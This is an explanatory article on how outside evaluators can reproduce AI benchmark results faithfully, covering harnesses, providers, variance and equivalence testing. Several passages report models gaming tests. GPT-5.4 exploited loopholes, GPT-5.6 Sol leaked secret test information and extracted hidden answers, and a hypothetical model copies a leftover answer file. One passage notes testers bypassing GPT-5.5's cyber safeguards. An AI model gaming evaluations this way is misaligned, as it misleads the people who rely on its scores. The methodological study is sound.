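# Keeping AI evaluations faithful when outsiders run them without the original developers

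## What repeating an AI evaluation faithfully involves

An AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. The first people to run an evaluation usually know it well, because they wrote the test or made the model. Other people then rerun it, sometimes years later and on newer models, with little more than a paper, a code repository and a published score to guide them. Their score is useful only if it means roughly what the original one meant, and that depends on many details that published descriptions often omit. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

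### Independent evaluators and the use of their results

An independent evaluator is an organization that runs an evaluation but is not the model developer (the company or group that made the model) or under its direction. Some are government institutes. The British AI Security Institute states in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Nine countries and the European Union also work on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued a guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026).

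Among the non-profits, METR estimates how long a task an AI system can finish on its own, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on new models under documented settings. Universities take part too. For example, the Princeton University group that wrote *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) studies how reliably AI agents perform. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the head of Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for legislation on independent verification, estimated that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

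Model developers use evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model, postpone it or add safeguards. Regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that businesses use them to judge whether a system can take over a particular task. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wants outside assessments to confirm companies' own safety claims and supplement their expertise.

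How much companies act on the results is harder to establish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have acted without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator, so 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of findings that received no such response.

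### One small test, from question to score

Suppose a university accounting group builds a test called Ledger in 2024 to see whether AI models can find and correct a mistake in a small firm's books. The test and its numbers are invented. The group is the test author, the person or body that builds an evaluation.

Ledger has 40 items. Each is a folder with a bank statement and a spreadsheet of the firm's accounts that contains one planted error. The group keeps a corrected copy of each spreadsheet as the answer. The model receives a text, called the prompt, with the information that the accounts and the statement disagree and instructions to correct the wrong entry, save the file and explain the mistake in one sentence.

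Repeating an evaluation faithfully also involves matching the sampling settings. A language model writes one small piece of text (a token) at a time, choosing each partly by chance, and the temperature setting controls how large a part chance plays. Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. Ledger sets the temperature to zero to try to get the same answer every time, but the International Network warns that outputs still vary at zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches.

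A model can only produce text, so Ledger needs a harness, software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. (Many sources say "scaffold".) Ledger's harness sends the prompt, then carries out each request the model makes for a file or a calculation and returns the result, until the model signals that it has finished. Small design choices in the harness can determine whether the model completes a task. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that a model may finish a task in a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler one.

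The execution environment is what the tools act on. For Ledger, it is a sealed virtual computer with the item's folder, a specific version of a spreadsheet library and no internet connection. Environments break, even at large companies. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

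Ledger's scorer has two stages. A program compares the saved spreadsheet with the stored answer, cell by cell. The program can't grade the one-sentence explanation, so a second AI model, the judging model, grades it against a written rubric. Two human bookkeepers also grade a sample of the explanations to check whether the judging model is reliable. An item counts as solved if both the spreadsheet and the explanation pass.

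The provider and the budget are easy to forget because they are not in the test's own files. The provider is the company whose servers run the model and answer the evaluator's requests. When a model's weights are public, many providers may offer it, and they do not all serve it equally well. Epoch AI found providers that cut responses off below their advertised length limit. It also found one route through which the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive properly, so three levels of effort gave the same performance. The budget for Ledger is one attempt per item, 30 tool calls and 20,000 tokens of output.

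The accounting group runs a 2024 model, which solves 26 items, or 65%. All the choices behind that score, including the items, prompt, settings, tools, budget and scoring, make up the protocol, which the International Network defines as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". The 65% is the model's score under that protocol. Experimenters have measured how much a score moves when one part of the protocol changes, and some parts move it a lot.

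### What leaves with the test author, and what leaves with the model developer

Writers on evaluation often say "the developer" without specifying whether they mean the developer of the model or of the evaluation. Sometimes one company is both, as when OpenAI tests its own models on cyber exercises it built. For Ledger, the two are separate, and an independent evaluator may have to work without either.

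When the accounting group moves on to other work, the evaluator loses the people who know the choices that nobody wrote down. These include whether the program accepts "1,200.00" when the stored answer is "1200", how vague an explanation could be before the human bookkeepers failed it, and whether to count an item as a failure or try again when the provider's server times out. There is no standard way to handle timeouts. Epoch AI counted such errors as failures when comparing providers, but for the scores on its public benchmarking site, it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting.

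Choices of this kind can affect results more than the thing under study. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own ranking of eight model variants. They found that several of their results depended on undocumented decisions, including how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable. Any of these decisions could have changed a headline result without any change in the models' outputs.

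*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measures the problem in a neighbouring field, the study of probes, which are tools for reading information out of a model's internal activity. The paper compares 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with the published description but differing in details such as whether to shorten long prompts and which newline convention to use. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the results, more than any other single component and about ten times as much as the choice of model. The percentage will not carry over to benchmarks, but an evaluator working from a methods section also has to make choices that the description leaves open.

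Without the model developer, evaluators lose a different kind of knowledge: how to get the model to work properly and how to tell when it isn't. OpenAI says that it gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's best performance, asks them to run at least a baseline through its own coding agent, Codex, and shares records of the model's intermediate reasoning where evaluators need them to look for deception. The four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) get much more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) lists saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, technical documentation and conversations with the engineers responsible. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's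 own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An outsider running Ledger has the public interface, the public documentation and perhaps a published score to reproduce. If the model solves 15 items where the company reported 30, the cause may be the provider, the harness or a setting with an unhelpful default, and the evaluator has nobody to ask. One partial remedy, suggested by Epoch AI, is to run the test through the model developer's own servers and treat the result as a reference. Epoch AI adds that those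 servers often have weaker data security than other providers offer, which is a drawback for an evaluator whose items are secret.

### Four ways to repeat a test

People use "reproduce" for at least four activities, and a success at one of them may reveal very little about the others.

Re-scoring is the form of repetition that takes the fewest resources. The evaluator grades the stored outputs of the original run again, without running the model. For Ledger, this would show whether the scoring program had been failing correct spreadsheets over a comma. Re-scoring can change a result substantially. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first pass gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours (the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a set rate). Human reviewers then found that in some of the successful runs the model had exploited a loophole and had not done the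 work. Without those successes, OpenAI reports, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Re-scoring is possible only if someone has kept the outputs, as Epoch AI does by storing the prompt, response and score for every question. It cannot show how the model would have behaved with another harness or a larger budget.

Re-running means executing the original code again to get fresh outputs. It requires the original model as well as the code, and commercial models change or disappear. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, acknowledges this problem. It treats its stored measurements as the reference for checking the paper's numbers, and its protocol and code as the reference for repeating the study on new models.

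In re-implementation, the evaluator writes new code from a description of the test. This is more common than an outsider might expect. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, came with its own code, but Epoch AI reports that evaluators no longer use that code and build the test into their own software instead. Epoch compared four popular versions and found four different prompts and three different default temperatures. A new implementation can produce scores close to the original's on average but still differ widely on some tests. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, checked its own harness against 18 scores that other teams had published for their own models. The median difference was about two percentage points, but on two programming tests the gap was roughly 13, which the paper traced to differences in how the answers were generated or processed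 afterwards.

Finally, an evaluator can test the same ability by another method. Instead of using Ledger's folders, a firm might give the model last year's real accounts and have a bookkeeper review its corrections. If the model does well on both, that supports the claim that it can correct books more strongly than any number of Ledger runs could. If it fails on the real accounts, Ledger may be a poor guide to bookkeeping ability, and the failure doesn't show that anyone ran Ledger badly.

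Of these four, re-running and re-implementing count as replication, meaning a new run of the evaluation by people who did not run it first. How closely the new score should match the old one is a statistical question, but the two should almost never be expected to be identical.

### Fidelity to the protocol and fidelity to the ability

A run can be faithful to the written protocol, meaning it uses the same items, prompt, budget and scoring. It can also be faithful to the construct, which is the ability the author built the test to measure. Full fidelity requires both. The two may coincide for a while, but they diverge as models change.

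In 2026 an independent evaluator runs Ledger on a new model that reasons at length before it acts. On 18 of the 40 items, the model uses up its 20,000 tokens before saving the spreadsheet, so the scorer marks those items as failed. It solves 20 of the other 22, which gives it a score of 50%, below the 2024 model's 65%. That score is faithful to the protocol, but anyone who reads it as a measure of bookkeeping ability will conclude that the newer model is worse. When the evaluator raises the limit to 100,000 tokens, the score rises to 90%. This probably reflects the model's bookkeeping ability better, but it isn't comparable with the 65%, at least until someone runs the 2024 model with the higher limit too.

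The score can also be too high. Suppose the accounting group left a copy of one corrected spreadsheet elsewhere on the virtual computer. The 2024 model never looked for it, but the new model finds it and copies it instead of making the corrections. The program still awards the point, as the protocol prescribes.

Under current guidance, the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The International Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. OpenAI likewise recommends fixed conditions for comparing systems and the strongest credible setup for claims about capability, because a standard harness can understate what a model can do. This is sensible, but adapting a test has its own risks. An evaluator who reads the failed items and adds "check for swapped digits" to the prompt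 will get a higher score that measures the model's ability less accurately. To prevent this, the Network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the items and report results only on another, typically 20 to 30% of the total. For Ledger, that leaves 8 to 12 items, which is too few to tell most models apart.

Whether raising the token limit was faithful depends on why the limit was there. If the accounting group chose 20,000 tokens to save money, raising the limit doesn't change the test's purpose. If the group wanted to find out whether a model could do the job at a price a small firm would pay, the limit was part of the ability being tested, and the evaluator has removed that part. The number in the code is the same in both cases, so only the test author knows the reason unless somebody wrote it down.

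## How closely two faithful runs should agree

Suppose a second team reruns Ledger with everything the accounting group had, including the same model. The model solved 26 items in the accounting group's run and 23 in the second team's, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Neither team has made a mistake, since two runs of a 40-item test with the same setup will quite often differ by this much. Before calling a re-run unfaithful, an evaluator has to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

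### Variation between items and within them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical pool and splits the model's score on each item into two parts. One is the model's underlying success rate, the share of attempts it would get right if it tried the item endlessly. The other is the luck of the particular attempt, since a model with a 90% success rate on an item still scores either 1 or 0 on a single attempt.

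This gives two kinds of variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The between-item variance, B, measures how much success rates differ between items. The within-item variance, W, measures how much results differ between attempts at the same item, averaged over all items. For an item scored pass or fail with success rate p, the within-item variance is p(1 − p). It is zero when the model always or never solves the item and highest, at 0.25, when the model solves it half the time.

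If an evaluator runs n items k times each, then:

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)

Adding items reduces both the variance between items (B) and the variance between runs on the same item (W) in the average score, while adding runs reduces only the latter, because repeating the same items gives no information about items outside the test. Miller illustrates this with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, where B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Even unlimited runs would then remove only two-thirds of the variance of a single-run score.

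When two evaluators use the same items, the between-item term cancels. Each evaluator's score is the model's average success rate on the n items plus some average luck. The model and the items are the same, so the average success rate is the same number in both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. What remains is the difference between two independent averages of luck, each with variance W/(nk). The variances of independent quantities add up, so:

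variance of the difference = 2W/(nk)

Miller's formula for comparing two models has an extra term for how much the gap between their success rates varies across items. When both runs use the same model, that term is zero and the formula reduces to this one.

The between-item part can be dropped when checking whether a re-run followed the protocol, because that check is about the specific questions in the test. Some statisticians would object. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the same two components "data noise" and "prediction noise", and argues that most evaluations must account for both because people care about the underlying ability and not about the specific questions. That is right for someone choosing between two models. A check on fidelity to the protocol is about what Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Expanding the AI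 Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items. They distinguish it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that a test might have included.

### A worked example with 198 items

If two evaluators each run a 198-item test (the size of GPQA Diamond) once, and the within-item variance is 0.08, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 × 0.08 / 198, or about 0.0008. The square root of that, 2.8 percentage points, is the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance. If each evaluator runs the test sixteen times, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

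The gap between two faithful results falls within about two standard errors 95% of the time. Two faithful single runs can therefore easily differ by 5 points, while two faithful averages of sixteen runs should rarely differ by more than 1.4. For Ledger's 40 items, with the same within-item variance, the standard error of the gap between single runs is 6.3 points, so chance could easily explain the second team's 7.5-point shortfall.

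Published error bars are often the wrong measure of how closely two faithful runs should agree. Epoch AI runs most models sixteen times on GPQA Diamond and plots a standard error by Miller's method, which includes variation between items. For a model that averages 55%, with a within-item variance of 0.08, that standard error is about 3 points, nearly all of it from differences between items. If a re-run on the same items scored 3 points lower, the gap would be more than four standard errors once between-item variation is excluded, and the evaluator should look for a fault. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, also says that intervals from the usual simple average are too wide for accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

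The wide error bar is appropriate if the second evaluator uses different items, for example because the test author keeps the originals secret and supplies a fresh set. For the same model scoring 55%, the standard error of the gap is then 5.0 points with single runs and 4.2 with sixteen, so extra runs help little.

The formula also assumes that random variation is independent across items. A temporary problem at the provider can spoil dozens of items together, so two runs on different days may differ by more than the formula allows. Spreading the runs over several days makes this easier to spot.

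### Within-item variance in real evaluations

The figure of 0.08 is assumed but realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task in the last group, the average within-item variance would be 0.083, and any other success rates would make it smaller. Other tests are less stable. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, repeated one configuration five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. It passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

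Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) checked this more directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature. If the within-item variance is 0.08, the scores of single runs on 500 tasks should have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. In all but one of the combinations, the observed standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, which corresponds to a within-item variance between 0.05 and 0.16. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination.

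Their results also show that the variation comes from tasks a model solves on some attempts but not others. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview would solve an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The difference, 37% of tasks, is the inconsistent group, and the standard deviation was 1.5 points. For Devstral-2, a steadier model, that group was 27% of tasks and the standard deviation was 1.1 points.

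An average score doesn't show how consistently a model answers the same question. NIST compared two sets of questions from a reasoning benchmark, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both, but they answered each table question more consistently. With the same number of questions in each set, scores should therefore vary more between re-runs of the logic set.

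Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because this changes the model's behaviour and may simply turn within-item variance into between-item variance. Bjarnason and colleagues' data support him. On their own minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied from run to run by the same amount at both settings.

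Rankings may hold up better than scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up whole programs, compared three rounds of runs by the same agents. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 32.7% in one round and 40.2% in another, but it came first in all three. Only agents with similar scores changed places. Reproducing a ranking is therefore a much easier test for a re-run to pass than reproducing the scores.

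To apply the formula, an evaluator needs an estimate of the within-item variance, W. The easiest way to get one is to run each item several times, though sometimes a published figure will do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals 1 − 4W, so a consistency of 0.68 corresponds to a within-item variance of 0.08. When p comes from a small number of runs, k, this method underestimates W, and multiplying the result by k/(k − 1) corrects it.

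Item-by-item results from one run each can also reveal differences that the totals hide. The share of items on which two faithful single runs disagree should be about 2W, which is 16% in the worked example, or 32 items out of 198. If 60 items changed, something about the two runs was probably different, even if the totals matched exactly. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons between AI models and compressed versions of them. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

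### Showing that two scores are close enough

A statistically non-significant gap between two scores doesn't show that a re-run succeeded, though evaluators often conclude that it does. Suppose a fault in the second evaluator's harness costs the model 4 points on the 198-item test. With one run each, a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the fault only 29% of the time. Otherwise, the evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference" despite the broken harness. The rule also rewards evaluators for doing fewer runs, because that makes the test less likely to detect a difference. The mistake is common outside AI as well. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

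Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that everyone agrees in advance to treat as unimportant. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out.

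With a margin of 3 points, the procedure that Lakens describes uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a second score that is truly 3 or more points lower than the first, and the other tests whether they rule out one that is truly 3 or more points higher. The scores count as equivalent only if the data rule out both. An equivalent check is whether the interval from 1.645 standard errors below the observed gap to 1.645 standard errors above it lies entirely between −3 and +3.

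With one run each on the 198-item test, the interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 4.7 points, either side of the observed gap. Even if both evaluators got the same score, it would run from −4.7 to +4.7, so single runs can never show equivalence within 3 points. With sixteen runs each, the interval extends only 1.2 points either way, so the two averages count as equivalent if they differ by less than about 1.8 points.

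| Runs by each evaluator | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 (points) | Largest gap that shows equivalence (points) | Chance that two identical set-ups pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.6 | none | 0% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 36% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 99% |

A gap can be statistically significant and still pass. With sixteen runs each, a gap of 1.6 points is too large to attribute to chance but small enough to show equivalence, so the two set-ups probably differ slightly in a way that doesn't matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin. With one run each, a gap of 2 points is neither significant nor small enough to show equivalence, so the runs don't settle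 whether the set-ups agree.

The number of runs behind the original score matters as much as the number of runs by the second evaluator. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers on AI agents report a score from a single run. If the original score on the 198-item test came from one run, the standard error of the gap can't fall below 2.0 points, however many runs the second evaluator does. The interval would still extend at least 3.3 points either way, so nobody could show equivalence within 3 points. The only remedy is to run the original set-up more times, which an outsider may be unable to do.

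Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. For at least an 80% chance of passing when the two set-ups are identical, a 3-point margin requires each evaluator to do eight runs on 198 items, or 39 runs on Ledger's 40. The same rule applies to detecting an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Every extra run costs money, which limits how small a margin an evaluator can realistically choose.

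Few people who claim equivalence choose a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin beforehand. In one of Singh's experiments, two versions of a model, compressed by different methods, scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 items but disagreed on 17.7% of them. The small gap in scores doesn't prove that the methods are interchangeable, because Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 items. Even that is probably too few, because Lakens's formula has a stricter term for statistical power and gives about 3,800.

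A margin calculated after the results are in can't establish that two runs are equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when the judging model changes, reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, but only to show which effects the data exclude. In one replication the estimated effect was only −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could exclude only effects of 0.43 or more, so the paper classes the result as inconclusive.

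It makes sense to base the margin of agreement between two runs on how people use the score. If a buyer would switch models over a 5-point lead, a re-run that might be 5 points off wouldn't help that buyer. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. This is a poor rule for re-runs of AI evaluations, because an evaluator with a small budget would get a wide margin.

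### When two runs agree and both mislead

An equivalence test can show that two evaluators measured the same thing, but neither the test nor more runs can show whether it was the right thing to measure.

OpenAI gives an example from its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model practises attacks. These tasks take many steps, and the record of commands and results grows until it nears the limit of how much text a model can handle at once. Some harnesses use compaction, which preserves the information that matters for the task as the record grows. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs better on its ranges with compaction, and concludes that a harness without it understates what the model can do.

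Suppose two independent evaluators test GPT-5.5 with a harness from before compaction was common. Each runs the test sixteen times, and their averages differ by half a point. The two averages comfortably pass the equivalence test, but both understate the model's ability to attack a network. Like Ledger's token limit, the harness may have suited older models, which stopped long before the record grew too long.

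This is a model developer's account of its own model on its own ranges, so it needs independent confirmation. It is more credible because a company has little to gain from arguing that its model is better at cyberattacks than outside tests suggest. Compaction may also add variation between runs, because the harness may not preserve the same details each time. Bjarnason and colleagues used only harnesses that keep the full record, and left compaction's effect on variation to later work.

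### The case for a fixed harness and the case for a tuned one

An evaluator could avoid the GPT-5.5 problem by tuning the harness to each new model. Under current guidance, whether to do so depends on the claim, and both choices have drawbacks.

A fixed harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. If one model solves 60% of the items and another 50% with the same tools, budget and scoring, the difference can't be due to one evaluator spending an extra week on the prompts. A second evaluator can also copy a fixed harness exactly, and the formula for the variance of the difference then applies. With a tuned harness, the score depends on the tuner's skill and patience, and no formula predicts how much those will differ between two teams.

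No harness is neutral, which weakens the argument. A comparison without compaction partly measures how well models manage without it, so its ranking might not hold for people who use better tools. OpenAI suggests choosing a small set of standard harnesses in advance instead of a single one, which should help. It also proposes the open-source Codex as a common basis for comparing coding agents. Competitors may reasonably ask whether a harness from one model developer suits everyone's models equally well.

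The case for tuning is strongest when the claim is about danger. An attacker trying to break into a network will use whatever tools help, so a low score from a plain harness gives false reassurance. The same applies to tests of safeguards, the filters and monitors that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute's testers found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, then used Codex to build a harness that reapplied it throughout a conversation. Without such a harness, the test would have supported only a claim about less determined attackers.

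However, tuning has no natural stopping point. In another evaluation by the Institute, which OpenAI also cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget. A score from a tuned harness is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

How closely a second team's result should match the first depends on what the first team claimed. If it claimed that one model beats another under a fixed harness, the second team should get a similar result, and an equivalence test is the right check. If it claimed that a model can break into a network with a well-tuned harness, a competent second team should be able to reach at least roughly the same level. A much lower score may only mean that the second team's harness was worse, while a higher score would show that the first team had underestimated the model.

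METR's practice falls between the two. It first tests a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses among several harnesses and corrects failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The procedure for choosing a harness is the same for every model, but the harness may differ. Another team could replicate this if it had the development tasks and knew which kinds of failure METR corrects.

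### When the result depends on how cheating counts

Even with the harness settled, a model may behave in ways the test author didn't plan for. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

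METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, which in one evaluation gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The three estimates come from the same model, tasks and runs and differ only in how METR scored the cheating, but the largest is more than 20 times the smallest.

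Marking a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when it may have found an easier way. Discarding the attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. The 95% interval for the resulting estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

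Extra runs would give a more precise estimate of how often the model cheats under METR's instructions, but they would not settle which figure to report. METR believes that the rate of cheating depends on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A second team that reworded an instruction slightly might therefore see much less cheating and get a different time horizon under each of the three rules.

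METR had a rule for handling cheating and people to apply it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers then decide which scores to change. An independent evaluator with only the tasks and the scoring program would have to notice the cheating unaided. If it didn't, it could report a result of more than 270 hours while following every written instruction.

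Calculating a time horizon also involves choices. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR tested other reasonable curves on its existing data for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. In one experiment, an analyst changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the altered data produced a steeper curve.

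In the same analysis, the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals include this uncertainty, so they have the same problem as Epoch AI's error bars as a check on a re-run. The interval of 5 to 40 hours around GPT-5.6 Sol's 11-hour estimate largely reflects how the estimate might change with other tasks. Two teams that ran the same tasks and agreed on which attempts were cheating should get estimates much closer together than that.

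## Experiments that change one part of a test at a time

When two runs' scores differ by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up probably changed. To learn which parts matter, an experimenter can keep the model and the test items fixed, change one component and measure how much the score changes. Since 2024, a non-profit, several companies and a group of government institutes have published such experiments, mostly on science questions, programming and hacking exercises.

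### Prompts, harnesses and providers

The four versions of GPQA Diamond that Epoch AI compared use different prompts and temperatures, even though the test contains only multiple-choice questions and should be one of the easiest to re-implement. EleutherAI's version includes the words "Let's think step by step" and sets the temperature to 0 for models that run on a provider's servers. OpenAI's simple-evals also prompts for step-by-step reasoning, but requires the answer on a last line in a fixed format and sets the temperature to 0.5. Groq's openbench uses the same answer format and temperature as simple-evals but doesn't prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Its system message (a standing instruction that comes before the question) tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, whereas the system message in simple-evals varies by model. A second OpenAI version, from the company's gpt-oss code,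 prompts for only the letter of the answer and uses a temperature of 1.

Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The spread wasn't statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. Epoch AI adds that prompts had larger effects on older models.

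Changing the harness moves scores further. On SWE-bench Verified, a different harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Each harness has its own prompt, sampling settings and tools, so an evaluator who switches harnesses changes several components at once and can't attribute the 15-point difference to any one of them.

The interface that carries requests to the model can also affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators use its newer interface instead of the older one that most of the industry supports. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service. These are companies' claims about their own products, but they matter to outsiders, who tend to choose the standard interface because it lets them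 test everyone's models with the same code.

For its provider experiment, Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers and averaged four runs for each. It retried a failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong. Scores varied with the provider for every model, by amounts that differed from model to model. Epoch AI traced the differences to a range of faults:

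- Several providers, including DeepInfra, Parasail and GMICloud, refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and one route to Fireworks returned empty or incomplete answers before the model had reached its length limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised.
- Some limits were too low for the test. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI dropped providers that allowed less.
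- A few requests ran past the ten-minute timeout.
- Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.
- The reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss got lost between OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, and Amazon Bedrock.

Because errors counted as wrong answers, the experiment measured the reliability of the service along with the quality of the model's answers. An evaluator who keeps retrying until every question has an answer would remove some of the differences, but not those from shortened answers or lost settings. Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is awkward for evaluators, who usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out. (OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

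### Memory, processors and what the environment contains

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processor time, and the evaluator decides how much it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the company's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of the tasks crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

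The test's developers publish a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, but the documentation didn't explain how to enforce it. Anthropic, the outsider here, used a system that reserved that amount and shut a task down the moment it used more. The leaderboard's system lets a task exceed its allowance for a while. Anthropic's run went wrong because it enforced the published amounts more strictly than the developers did.

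Anthropic then ran one Claude model at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same harness and tasks. Crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score hardly changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that point and no limit, it rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

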